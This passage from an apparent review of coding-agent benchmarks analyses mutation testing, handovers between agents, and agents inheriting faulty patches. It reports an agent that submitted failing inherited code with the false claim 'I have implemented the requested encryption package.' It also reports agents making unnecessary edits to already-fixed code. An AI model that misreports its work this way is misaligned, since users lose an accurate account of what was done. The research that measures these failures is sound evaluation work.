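The agents mostly understood the specifications, since their programs passed most of the reference tests, but their own tests often left out combinations of inputs. For example, the code-search tool ast-grep has a command that accepts several files, and one mutant ignored the second file. Claude Opus 5 killed the mutant by testing the command with two files, but GPT-5.6 Sol used only one file and missed it. Unclear requirements don't explain the weak tests, because GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1% when it also received the working reference program.

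These mutants are hard to kill by design: 73% of them fail exactly one reference test, out of 679 for a typical program. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports mutation scores of 84% to 86% for three agents and 67% for human-written tests on its own projects. A mutation score is therefore meaningful only for the set of mutants it was measured on.

TestSuiteBench comes close to scoring a feature and its tests together, because agents write both from the same specification. But an agent never checks its program with the tests it wrote, so the results can't show how one affects the other.

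### Tests in real pull requests

Outside benchmarks, agents often submit code without tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents. Of the 4,387 that changed code, 49.6% also changed tests.

People often leave out tests too. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged Java pull requests and found test changes in 60.1% of those with agent involvement and 59.4% of those without. Within the same repository and for changes of the same size, the odds of a test change were 1.65 times higher when an agent was involved.

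A project's existing tests, used as pass-to-pass tests, can show that a new feature broke something old, but they can't be relied on to check the new code because they may never run it. Dipongkor and colleagues ran existing tests on merged pull requests, leaving out any test changes by the agent. The tests executed 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and only 27.0% in Python. The Java figure comes from 213 pull requests in ten projects, which were smaller than the others in the dataset. The Python figure comes from 1,664 pull requests, and in 64.8% of those the tests executed none of the changed lines.

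The agents' own tests helped most with features. In Java, they raised coverage of the changed lines from 39.7% to 87.0%, but across only 17 pull requests. In Python, they raised it from 18.3% to 31.3% across 364 pull requests, nearly three-quarters of which showed no improvement. Many of the Python tests ran code other than the lines the agent had just written.

Error handling was especially poorly covered. In Python, tests never executed 82.3% of the lines that raise an error. The complete `parse_duration` has two such `raise` lines, so a score based on coverage of the agent's own code would often penalise agents for including error handling.

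### What a joint score would need

A joint score needs hidden tests to check the agent's code and mutants to check the agent's tests. Suppose the hidden tests for `parse_duration` check `1h30m` and the two errors, and the mutants are the four described above.

| Submission | Coverage of its own code | Hidden tests passed | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete function, one test | 10/10 | 1/3 | 2/4 |
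| Complete function, same test | 12/14 | 3/3 | 2/4 |
| Complete function, three tests | 14/14 | 3/3 | 4/4 |

An evaluator can use the hidden tests to tell the incomplete function from the complete one, and the mutants to tell the weak tests from the thorough ones. The mutants have to be made from the reference version because an incomplete function has no error checks to remove, so its mutants could not reveal that the tests for those checks are missing.

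The agent's tests must also pass on the reference version before they get credit for killing mutants. Otherwise a test that always fails would kill them all. Ideally the harness would run the tests on several correct versions, as Lu and colleagues did for repairs. A test might fail on the reference version because of a detail the request didn't specify, such as the wording of an error message.

If a leaderboard needs a single number, it could use the mutation score for a resolved task and 0 for an unresolved one. The three submissions would then score 0, 0.5 and 1. Good tests submitted with faulty code would score 0, so the leaderboard should still show the separate results.

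All of this requires an interface that lets each set of tests run on each version of the code. The simplest solution is to specify the interface in the request, as Zhou and colleagues do. Command-line programs have a natural interface, since a test only has to supply arguments and read the output. The drawback of specifying the interface is that the agent no longer designs that part of the feature.

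An adapter would leave the design to the agent. If the agent's tests call `to_seconds`, one line is enough to run them on the reference version:

```python
from durations import parse_duration as to_seconds
```

A similar line would let the hidden tests run on the agent's code. If the agent's function returns an object instead of a number, the adapter has to convert the result, which might hide a fault. For example, an adapter that rejected empty text would make the incomplete function look better than it is.

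The harness should therefore limit adapters to changing names, argument order and data types. It can also check an adapter by wrapping the reference version and each mutant in the agent's interface, then using the adapter to convert them back. The hidden tests should still pass on the reference and fail on every mutant. This would catch an adapter that added its own check for empty text, because the mutant without that check would now pass.

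## How can an unfinished patch serve as a starting point?

A benchmark can start an agent from an unfinished patch Y (an *inherited start*) instead of from the untouched base state R (a *clean start*). The agent that wrote Y is the *predecessor*, and the agent that takes over is the *successor*. Scores from inherited starts depend heavily on how the designer sets up the handover, so two benchmarks that use unfinished patches may measure different abilities.

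### What the designer has to choose

In the earlier `average` example, a predecessor made `report` skip empty lists, but `average([])` still crashed. A weak predecessor often patches the wrong place like this, and a good successor should discard most of the patch. A strong predecessor may leave a patch that lacks only one check, and the successor should keep nearly all of it. A high score shows skill at rejecting bad work in the first case and at finding small gaps in the second.

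Whether inherited code works seems to matter more than whether a person or an agent wrote it. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) compared agent-written and developer-written code over sequences of changes to the same projects. Agents succeeded on 56.6% of the next tasks when they inherited agent-written code that passed all the earlier tests, and on 54.3% when they started from the developers' code, a difference within the margin of error.

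The designer also chooses when the predecessor stops. An interrupted patch is usually incomplete, although it may already be correct. A submitted patch looks finished, so the successor first has to discover that something is wrong. Li and colleagues use only submitted patches that fail the hidden tests. Keeping only failing patches tends to select harder tasks, as it did in SWETRY.

There are three common ways to supply the patch:

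- **Quoted in the prompt.** SWETRY does this. The files are still in state R, so the successor can ignore Y at no cost.
- **Applied to the files without a commit.** The successor starts from R∘Y. The command `git diff` shows which existing lines the predecessor changed, and the successor can still restore R.
- **Committed.** Y becomes part of the project's recorded history and looks like accepted code. A successor that checks only for uncommitted changes will find none. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, commit the earlier change in their main setting.

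The evaluation harness has to match this choice. If Y is committed, the successor's changes form a separate patch Z, and the harness must run the hidden tests on R∘Y∘Z. If it applied Z alone to R, it would test a program the successor never saw.

The agent that takes over the patch may be told nothing about the earlier attempt, or it may get a warning, a summary, a complete record or a written review. If it has to find the fault unaided, the score partly reflects how well it diagnoses faults, but a review that names the fault leaves it little to diagnose.

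Finally, the designer decides whether to run the same agent from a clean start as well, the comparison missing from the published SWETRY results. The effect of the patch is then a simple difference:

effect of inheriting Y = resolve rate from R∘Y − resolve rate from R

Both rates must come from the same agent, tasks and budget. A fair comparison between successors also requires that they all inherit the same work. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) therefore uses the same earlier history and handover point for every model it compares.

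### Four ways to pass on the work

In *Handoff Debt*, Dipesh KC and Anjila Budathoki measured how much work a successor has to repeat when it knows little about what its predecessor did. They selected 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that human annotators had expected to take between 15 minutes and four hours. An agent running the open model Qwen3.6-27B worked on each task, and the researchers saved the state of the repository at up to three points:

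1. after the first edit to the source code (75 points);
2. after the first result from a test, build or similar check that followed an edit (75 points);
3. after the first edit that followed a failed check (31 points).

This gave 181 starting points. A successor continued from each one under four conditions. In the *files only* condition, it got the issue and the repository as the predecessor had left it. In the *raw trace* condition, it also got the log of the predecessor's commands, results and edits up to that point. *Summary notes* condensed the log into prose. *Structured notes* used fixed fields, such as the files changed, the last test command and its result, what remained uncertain, and what to do next.

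Every prompt, including the files-only successor's, included a notice that the agent was taking over from a predecessor and that the task might already be solved, partly solved or wrongly solved. It also included instructions to check the predecessor's claims against the code and to avoid starting again unless the existing changes were clearly wrong.

Three open models of similar size each served as the successor. KC and Budathoki measured effort in *agent events*, which include both the successor's actions and the results they returned. Each cell below gives the resolve rate and the median number of events.

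| Context | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B | Devstral Small 2 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Raw trace | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Summary notes | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Structured notes | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Context reduced the median number of events by between 20% and 59%. It also reduced total prompt tokens by between 42% and 63%, even though the raw trace made the first prompt about 12 times longer. A successor with a long first prompt needed fewer turns afterwards. These totals don't include writing the notes.

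Inheriting only a predecessor's files seems to have saved successors almost no effort. As predecessors starting from scratch on the same 75 tasks, Qwen, Gemma and Devstral had median runs of 107, 49 and 167 events. If those figures cover whole runs, as they appear to, successors that inherited only files worked about as long.

The saving in effort persisted in further runs. When KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the Qwen handovers three times each, context still reduced median events by 43% to 59%. They also tested all nine pairings of the three models as predecessor and successor, including each model with itself, and the raw trace saved events in every pairing.

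The gains in resolve rate were smaller and less consistent. The raw trace raised the rate by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points, a statistically significant gain for each successor. The gains from notes were significant only for Devstral. The significant results are a little less certain than they look, because the statistical tests treat the 181 points as independent, although they come from only 75 tasks.

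No form of context worked best on every task. In one Sphinx task, only the successor with the raw trace produced a correct repair. In another, only the successor with structured notes did, because the notes recorded the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the predecessor's partial fix. In a pytest task, the structured notes left it unclear whether the predecessor's tests had passed, and the successor that received them failed, while those with the raw trace or the summary succeeded. Each condition was run only once per task, so chance may have affected these results.

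Structured notes can also leak the results of hidden tests. One field labels the state of the work, for example as unresolved, and if that label is based on the hidden tests, the successor learns from it whether anything is left to fix. A designer who copies the format should base the label on the predecessor's own checks.

### Some of the starting points were already solved

At 61 of the 181 points, the repository already passed the hidden tests, so the successor only had to recognise this and avoid breaking anything. At 110 points the repair was incomplete, and at the remaining 10 the predecessor had broken something that used to work.

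These groups need separate scores, because a successor that submitted the inherited code unchanged would resolve 61 of the 181 points, or 33.7%. Devstral, given only the files, resolved 34.3%. An overall score near 34% could therefore come from an agent that does nothing, or from one that finishes a fair amount of work but breaks some of what already worked.

On the 110 points that still needed work, the resolve rates were much lower.

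| Successor | Files only | Raw trace | Summary notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 23.6% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 26.4% |
| Gemma | 17.3% | 23.6% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Devstral | 13.6% | 24.5% | 16.4% | 20.9% |

Successors given only the files resolved 13.6% to 23.6% of these points, and adding the best form of context for each model raised the range to 23.6% to 28.2%. Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of notes than with none.

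The split also changes how to interpret Devstral's overall gain. Devstral resolved 17 points more with summary notes than with files only. The published percentages imply that just three of those points came from completing unfinished repairs, while 13 came from no longer breaking repairs that already worked. The notes mostly helped Devstral leave correct code alone, which is valuable in practice but is a different skill from completing a repair.

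The savings in effort may likewise come from points that were already solved, since a successor that reads in the log that the tests have passed can stop early. The medians cover all 181 points. Reporting the number of events separately for solved and unsolved points would show how much of the saving came from unfinished work.

Context helped most after a failed check, when the files alone don't show what the predecessor tested or why it made its last edit. With the raw trace, Devstral's resolve rate at these points rose from 19.4% to 38.7%, but there were only 31 such points, so the gain is six repairs.

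### Handing over to a stronger or weaker model

*Handoff Debt* has no runs that start from scratch, so it can't show whether inheriting the work was better than starting again. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Handoff Tax*, using all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They paired a cheap, weaker model with an expensive, stronger one in two families, Claude (Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7) and GPT (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol).

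In each run, one model of a pair worked for a set number of steps, then the other took over. The researchers tried seven switching points, the latest at the median length of the first model's runs. The second model always inherited the edited files. It also got the full record of the first model's work, a summary written by either model, or just a message that a previous agent had worked on the task.

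The table shows resolve rates averaged over the seven switching points. Each row includes only tasks the first model was still working on at the switch, and the clean-start figure covers the same tasks.

| Successor | Clean start | Files only | Files and full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, after Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 72.4% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after Luna | 83.7% | 79.7% | 67.5% |
| Haiku 4.5, after Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 60.9% | 65.6% |
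| GPT-5.6 Luna, after Sol | 63.6% | 75.4% | 81.0% |

From left to right, the resolve rate falls when a stronger model receives a weaker model's files and then its record as well, and rises when a weaker model receives the same from a stronger one. The difference between the last two columns is statistically significant in all four rows.

Ganz and colleagues express the results as the share of the gap between the two models that a handover recovers:

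quality recovery = 100 × (rate after handover − weaker model's rate) / (stronger model's rate − weaker model's rate)

On the tasks in the table's second row, Luna alone resolved 58.7%. For Sol taking over with the full record, the formula gives a recovery of 100 × (67.5 − 58.7) / (83.7 − 58.7), or about 35%. The published figure is 36% because the researchers calculated recovery at each switching point before averaging. When Sol took over with only the files, recovery was 84%.

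Luna's record may have hurt Sol's results because Sol relied on Luna's mistaken conclusions, which a good summary would preserve. The record's length alone probably doesn't explain the harm, since Sol resolved only 68.8% with a much shorter summary, whichever model wrote it.

The step counts support this reading. The averages imply that Sol took about 7 steps after the handover when it had the full record and about 15 when it had only the files. *Handoff Debt* treats such extra steps as a drawback, because the successor is rediscovering what its predecessor knew. But Sol's resolve rate was 12 points higher when it had only the files and investigated for itself. A benchmark that rewards short continuations could therefore favour agents that trust a bad predecessor.

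The extra work didn't help weaker successors. Without the stronger model's record, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the handover as it did with that model's summary, Luna took twice as many, and both resolved fewer tasks.

For the Claude pair, restarting was also cheaper than continuing. When Opus took over with Haiku's full record, the average run cost $1.61 because Opus had to process a long history at every step. Abandoning Haiku's work and starting Opus afresh would have cost $0.90, including what was already spent on Haiku, and resolved more tasks. For the GPT pair, continuing with the full record was cheaper than restarting ($0.36 compared with $0.51) but far less accurate. The restart figures are estimates that combine existing runs, on the assumption that a fresh attempt would go exactly as the clean start did.

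The timing of the switch also matters. With the full record, Opus recovered 57% of the quality gap when Haiku handed over early and 39% when it handed over late. A benchmark that interrupts predecessors at a different stage could therefore report a noticeably different score for the same successor.

### Starting from a failed run

*Recovery-Bench* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) starts agents from runs known to have failed. Its tasks come from Terminal-Bench, where an agent works through a command line and may install software or change settings as well as edit code. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, attempted each task, and the researchers kept the failed runs. Another agent then started in the environment left by one of those runs.

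In Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), five models averaged 26.3% on the original Terminal-Bench and 11.2% on the recovery version. Some of the drop may come from the choice of tasks, because the recovery version excludes tasks that GPT-4o-mini solved. That effect is probably small, since even the best of the five models solved only 34.8% of the original tasks.

Models did worse when they inherited the environment of a failed run than when they started clean. They did worse still when they also got a summary of that run, and worst with its full list of actions. The researchers call this *context pollution*, meaning that mistakes left in the environment or the prompt mislead the model that takes over.

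The ranking of the models also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet was first on the original tasks and third on the recovery tasks. GPT-5 scored only 20.2% on the original tasks but came first in recovery. The scores for these 2025 models are out of date, but the change in order is a good reason to report results from inherited starts separately from those from clean starts.

### A faulty patch with a review

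A human developer who takes over a rejected patch often has a reviewer's comments to work from. *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation in Python, Java and C++. The agent gets the issue, a faulty patch and a written review, and its new version counts as correct if it passes the project's tests.

Most of the faulty patches are failed repairs by small models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4.1-nano. For each Python issue, Gemini 2.5 Flash also made a faulty patch by adding a common kind of bug to the reference patch. The successor therefore starts from either a failed repair, which may follow the wrong approach entirely, or an altered reference patch, which is mostly right. A language model judged that most patches in a sample of 100 faulty Python patches took an incorrect approach, which means many are wrong rather than unfinished.

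Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the reviews, and it could see the reference patch, which a real reviewer of an open issue could not. After reading a sample, Sonwane and colleagues concluded that the reviews were informative without giving away the whole solution. The reviews also give the agent a diagnosis that successors in the other experiments had to make themselves. Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models are better at correcting an error once they know where it is than at finding it.

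Reviews look more helpful for Python on matched tasks than in the overall scores. DeepSeek-V3.1 resolved 56.4% of the Python issues from a clean start and 52.2% of the review tasks, but only 164 of the 273 issues had a review task, and the others were easier.

| Language | Resolved only with patch and review | Resolved only from a clean start |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 22 | 20 |
| Java | 15 | 4 |
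| C++ | 4 | 2 |

Only the Java difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Even for Java, the experiment doesn't show what helped, because the agent got the patch and the review together. The review may have helped enough to outweigh harm from the patch. Testing the agent with only the patch and with only the review would show how much each contributed.

### Why the findings on context conflict

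More context helped in *Handoff Debt* but hurt in *Recovery-Bench*. In the experiments by Ganz and colleagues, it helped or hurt depending on which model took over. The designs differ in several ways.

| Design | Predecessor | Which runs it uses | Most context a successor gets | Comparison with a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Handoff Debt* | similar-sized model | interrupted, any outcome | raw trace or notes | no |
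| Ganz and colleagues | weaker or stronger model | interrupted, any outcome | full record or summary | yes, same tasks |
| *Recovery-Bench* | much weaker model | failed | full list of actions | yes, original benchmark |
| Sonwane and colleagues | mostly small models | failed | review by a model that saw the answer | yes, same tasks in part of the analysis |

The relative strength of the two models is the explanation that best fits all the results on context. GPT-4o-mini was much weaker than the models that took over from it, and its record hurt their performance, just as Haiku's record hurt Opus's. The models in *Handoff Debt* were closer in ability. Among the three successors, Devstral did worst with files only and gained most from Qwen's trace, which resembles a weaker model taking over from a stronger one.

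Whether the earlier run failed or was interrupted could also matter. A failed run usually contains at least one bad decision, which a successor will see if it reads the whole record, while an interrupted run may have been going well. Whether the code works at handover can't be the only factor, since the raw trace helped all three successors on the 110 points that were still unresolved. But some of those predecessors might have gone on to succeed.

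How the record is presented to the successor seems to matter less. KC and Budathoki labelled the trace as another agent's history and told the successor to verify it. Ganz and colleagues placed the record in the conversation as if the successor had done the work itself. When they added a message saying that a different model had written it, Opus's resolve rate rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%. They didn't tell Opus to check the earlier claims, so a stronger warning might have a larger effect.

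Two recent benchmarks bear on how much history an agent should get, but neither settles the question. In *Switch-SWE* (2026), an agent leaves an unfinished task for another one in the same repository and later returns. Even though its code was kept, its resolution rate was on average 11.5% lower than in uninterrupted work. A system that selected the relevant history and kept explicit notes on the state of the task improved results by 5.5% to 15.5%. In *Take It From Here* (2026), six agents took over ongoing projects and each received 37 requests. They succeeded in 11 of 222 attempts (4.95%) with the full project history and 6 (2.70%) with a filtered version, which is too few successes to show that filtering does harm.

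To separate the effect of the predecessor's strength from that of its success, researchers would need to give the same successors failed and successful runs from both weak and strong predecessors. Ganz and colleagues ran each weaker model alone on every task, so they could start by dividing their existing handovers according to whether that model eventually solved the task. If Haiku's record made Opus do worse even on tasks that Haiku solves alone, past failure would not be the main cause.

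## What do agents do with a faulty patch that looks finished?

Agents usually read the patch, change little and submit it with its faults, including faults they avoid when they do the whole task themselves. Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks, SWE-Residual (Li et al., October 2026) and FixedBench (Gloaguen et al., May 2026). In both, the agent taking over gets the original request and the changed code, but no handover notes and no warning that the earlier attempt failed.

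### How SWE-Residual collects faulty work

To get patches that look finished, Li and colleagues had three open models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-3.8-27B and GLM-5.3) attempt tasks from two existing benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, with up to eight hours per attempt. DeepSWE has 113 long programming tasks in code repositories. Terminal-Bench, which *Recovery-Bench* also uses, has 89 tasks that may involve a whole machine.

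They kept a run's final state only if the agent had declared the task complete, the hidden tests still failed, and the agent had changed something more lasting than caches or logs. They dropped runs ended by infrastructure failures and kept only one copy of identical results.

Two people then independently checked that each remaining state contained a coherent attempt at the task and that the hidden tests were consistent with the request. Without the check on the tests, the collection might include correct patches that a bad hidden test had rejected. Some runs had hundreds of steps, so the reviewers read a summary of each run instead of the full record. GLM-5.3 wrote the summaries, including those of its own runs.

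The reviewers accepted 207 states, and Li and colleagues rebuilt them so that other agents could start from them. For DeepSWE, they applied the predecessor's patch to the base state without committing it. For Terminal-Bench, they replayed the predecessor's commands on a fresh machine and saved the result, including any running programs. Nine states failed at this step because the replay or the environment broke or because the hidden tests no longer returned a valid failure. That left 198 states, with 165 from 90 DeepSWE tasks and 33 from 21 Terminal-Bench tasks.

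The median DeepSWE patch changes nine files and adds 1,164 lines. In the median run, the predecessor took 134 steps over about 48 minutes. The median state passes 98.4% of the hidden tests, and 53.3% of the states fail only one to three. These test results may overstate how close the work is to completion, because the hidden tests include pass-to-pass tests, which the base state also passes, and a single failing test can require a lot of new code.

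The successor gets the same request, instructions, agent harness and budget as an agent with a clean start. It can read any tests and notes the predecessor left behind, and it can discard the inherited work. Li and colleagues call this protocol *blind continuation*. Unlike in *Handoff Debt*, every starting state fails, so an agent that submits the inherited code unchanged scores zero.

### The same tasks from two starting points

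Some tasks have two or three inherited states. Li and colleagues average the results within each task, then across tasks, so an agent that repairs one of a task's three states gets a third of a point for that task. They compare the overall average with the same agent's score from a clean start on the same tasks.

| Agent | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, inherited | Loss in points | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, inherited | Loss in points |
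|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 52.2 | 47.6% | 14.3% | 33.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 53.5 | 38.1% | 14.3% | 23.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 32.0 | 71.4% | 36.5% | 34.9 |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 44.8 | 42.9% | 20.6% | 22.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 20.6 | 33.3% | 12.7% | 20.6 |

Every agent did much worse with the inherited patch than without it. On DeepSWE, Gemini 3.8 Flash would probably have done better by deleting more than a thousand lines of mostly working code and starting again.

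The ranking on DeepSWE also changed. Qwen 3.8 Flash was last of the five agents from a clean start, 17.8 points behind GLM-5.3 Flash, but second when starting from an inherited patch, 15.2 points ahead of it. With 90 tasks, differences this large in opposite directions are unlikely to be chance. Someone using clean-start scores to choose an agent to finish other agents' work would have picked Gemini 3.8 Flash, although GPT-6 Sol repaired considerably more.

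On Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Sol led from both starts, and the order of the other agents changed little. That part of the benchmark has only 21 tasks, so each task is worth almost five points and small differences between agents mean very little.

### Harder tasks and lucky runs

Both scores in the table above cover the same tasks, so harder tasks can't explain the losses, though they might for SWETRY. Li and colleagues also chose the tasks based on failures by the three predecessor models, not by the five agents under test, so the selection doesn't favour either of an agent's two scores.

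Li and colleagues also grouped the states by the model that had produced them. Every agent's score fell in every group, by 19.0 to 51.8 points, so the result does not depend on the states left by any one model.

In another analysis, they took the DeepSWE tasks that each of three agents had solved from a clean start and counted how often that agent failed them from an inherited one. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 75.4% of the time, GLM-5.3 Flash 79.0% and Qwen 3.8 Flash 63.4%. These rates are harder to interpret because some of the clean-start successes were probably lucky, and the agent might have failed the same task on a second clean run. The paper doesn't report a repeat clean run, which would show how often that happens.

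The clean-start scores do put a rough limit on luck. Suppose that an agent solves each task with some fixed probability p, which can differ between tasks, and that its runs are independent. Among tasks it has solved once, the expected failure rate on a second clean run is

1 − (average of p²) / (average of p)

The average of p² is never smaller than the square of the average of p, so this rate can't exceed 1 minus the average of p, which is the agent's ordinary failure rate. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, that limit is 27.8%, far below its observed rate of 75.4%. The limits for GLM-5.3 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash are 31.1% and 48.9%, also below their observed rates.

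Luck therefore can't plausibly explain the DeepSWE result, though it may account for a good part of Qwen's. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's observed failure rate of 61.9% is below its limit of 66.7%, so luck alone could explain it. These limits are estimates from one run per task. The losses in the table are better evidence because they don't depend on selecting tasks that the agent once solved.

### Acceptance bias

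Li and colleagues observed that successors work out what is left to do from the predecessor's patch and don't go back to the request to see what the patch lacks. They call this *acceptance bias* and measured it on DeepSWE in several ways. In the table, "missed files" are files that the reference patch changes but the predecessor did not.

| Agent | Failed runs that end with the same tests failing | Those tests passed, clean start | Those tests passed, inherited start | Predecessor's lines kept in failed runs | Runs that change a missed file, clean start | Runs that change a missed file, inherited start |
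|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 78.9% | 87.3% | 23.4% | 95.7% | 40.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.8% | 88.4% | 27.5% | 97.2% | 43.5% | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 88.2% | 77.6% | 14.4% | 98.6% | 45.7% | 8.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 58.9% | 84.1% | 47.7% | 91.1% | 41.2% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 72.0% | 72.8% | 39.1% | 86.4% | 47.9% | 14.6% |

The third and fourth columns give the most convincing evidence and cover all the tests that fail in the inherited states, including those in runs that went on to succeed. Agents passed 72.8% to 88.4% of these tests when they did the task from the beginning, so they were able to implement most of the missing behaviour. When they started from the inherited state, they passed only 14.4% to 47.7%.

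In 58.9% to 88.2% of failed runs, the agent ended with exactly the same test failures it inherited. Li and colleagues emphasise this result most, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that inherits a single failing test, and neither fixes it nor breaks anything else, must end with the same failure however hard it tried. Many of the inherited states fail very few tests. The measure is more informative for states with many failing tests, where a partial repair would be visible, but the paper doesn't report those separately.

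Keeping most of the predecessor's lines isn't necessarily a mistake, since most of the inherited code works. For three agents, success rates were 14.0 to 22.7 percentage points lower in runs that kept an unusually large share of that code. This doesn't show that keeping code causes failure, because a successful repair often requires changing some of the inherited lines.

Agents changed at least one of the missed files in over 40% of clean runs but in no more than 15% of inherited runs, even though they opened such files in 37.6% to 64.0% of the inherited runs. The clean-run rates are all below 50%, however, so a different design may not need those files, and leaving them unchanged is sometimes correct.

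On a task called one-dump, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash was asked for an encryption package and inherited a state that failed 11 hidden tests. It reviewed the predecessor's changes, ran the package's tests, which all passed, and submitted after 43 steps without editing a file. In its final message it wrote, "I have implemented the requested encryption package." The reference patch changes `encryption/encryption.go`, which the predecessor had never touched. In its clean run, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed that file and passed all 11 tests. Qwen 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash also left those 11 tests failing.

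The passing package tests were poor evidence that the patch in that run was correct, since any tests the predecessor wrote may have the same gaps as its code. A successor that relied on those tests would then miss the same problems.

GPT-6 Sol identified the fault in the inherited work and tried to repair it in 11 of the 30 failed runs that Li and colleagues sampled, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash each did so in at most 2 of 30. GPT-6 Sol still lost 32 points on DeepSWE, so identifying the fault does not ensure a successful repair.

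None of the agents discarded the inherited work and started again, just as USEagent failed to discard a misplaced patch. But these agents had a good reason to keep the work, because the changes were uncommitted. Deleting them could have destroyed the user's only copy, and the request didn't give permission for that. An agent could save a copy before starting again, or read the request line by line and test the inherited code against it. Agents changed few of the missed files, which suggests that they rarely tested the code against the request thoroughly.

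### FixedBench and the decision to edit

SWE-Residual contains only faulty work, so it can't penalise an agent that distrusts everything it inherits. FixedBench also includes inherited code that is correct. Gloaguen and colleagues define three starting states for an issue from SWE-bench Verified:

- R, the untouched repository, where the agent should repair the bug.
- R∘Y, the repository with a faulty patch applied, where the agent should also repair the bug.
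- R∘X*, the repository with the reference patch applied, where the agent should leave the code alone.

The main experiment uses the third state on 200 tasks. This state represents a common situation in which a bug has been fixed but its report is still open. An agent succeeds if it leaves the program's code unchanged, though it may edit tests, comments and documentation. Across five models, agents made unnecessary code changes in 35% to 65% of the tasks. Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 65.0% of them and GPT-5.4 mini in 60.5%.

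Gloaguen and colleagues generated the faulty patches with GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, and kept 150 tasks on which its patch failed the tests. Sonnet 4.6 resolved 8.7% of these tasks when it started from the faulty patch and 27.3% when it started from clean code. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rates were 5.3% and 24.4%. In most of the failures, the agent did not try to repair the faulty code. Sonnet 4.6 left it unchanged in 70.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 77.3%.

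Across the two experiments, Sonnet 4.6 edited 35.0% of the correct repositories and 29.3% of the faulty ones, while GPT-5.4 mini edited 39.5% and 22.7%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but there is no sign that these agents edited code more often when it needed editing.

Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the unnecessary edits to an *action bias*, a tendency to change code because the request appears to call for a change. Acceptance bias seems to be the opposite tendency, but both could come from the same weakness. An agent that can't tell whether inherited code is correct has to rely on other cues, such as the wording of the request or how complete the patch looks, and can end up either changing correct code or accepting faulty code.

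*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* asked ten models to review finished implementations without telling them who had written each one. For each wrong implementation, the reviewers also saw a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, but it accepted 77.0% of the wrong implementations while rejecting 7.8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40.4% of the wrong ones, but it also rejected 58.4% of the correct ones. The reviewers could write and run their own tests, so the difficulty wasn't simply that they had to judge code by reading it.

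The clean-start figures in FixedBench need some caution. Starting from clean code, Sonnet 4.6 resolved 72.0% of the 200 tasks but only 27.3% of the 150 used for the faulty patches. Those 150 are harder because they were chosen from tasks a weaker model had failed, but that can't explain the whole gap if they are part of the same 200. Sonnet 4.6 would then have resolved 41 of the 150 and at most all 50 of the others, or 91 of 200 (45.5%). Either some of the 150 tasks come from outside the 200 or the researchers measured the two rates differently. Performance falls from clean code to a faulty patch, as in SWE-Residual, but the exact size of the drop is less certain.

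### Telling the agent to reproduce the bug first

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent to check that the bug exists before changing anything. Gloaguen and colleagues compared four instructions on the repositories that already had the correct fix, and measured how often each model left the code alone.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue text only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
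| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is absent, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The improvement came when the instruction also said that making no change was acceptable. Gloaguen and colleagues examined records of Sonnet 4.6's runs to find out why. The model recognised about equally often under both instructions that the bug was already fixed (79.5% and 81.0%), but it was less likely to edit the code anyway when told that it could leave it unchanged. A language model labelled the records and made some mistakes, but these seem unlikely to have hidden a difference in recognition large enough to explain the result.

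Raising the agent's reasoning effort helped very little. GPT-5.4 mini left the fixed code alone in 61.5% to 65.8% of tasks across four effort levels, a range well within the margin of error.

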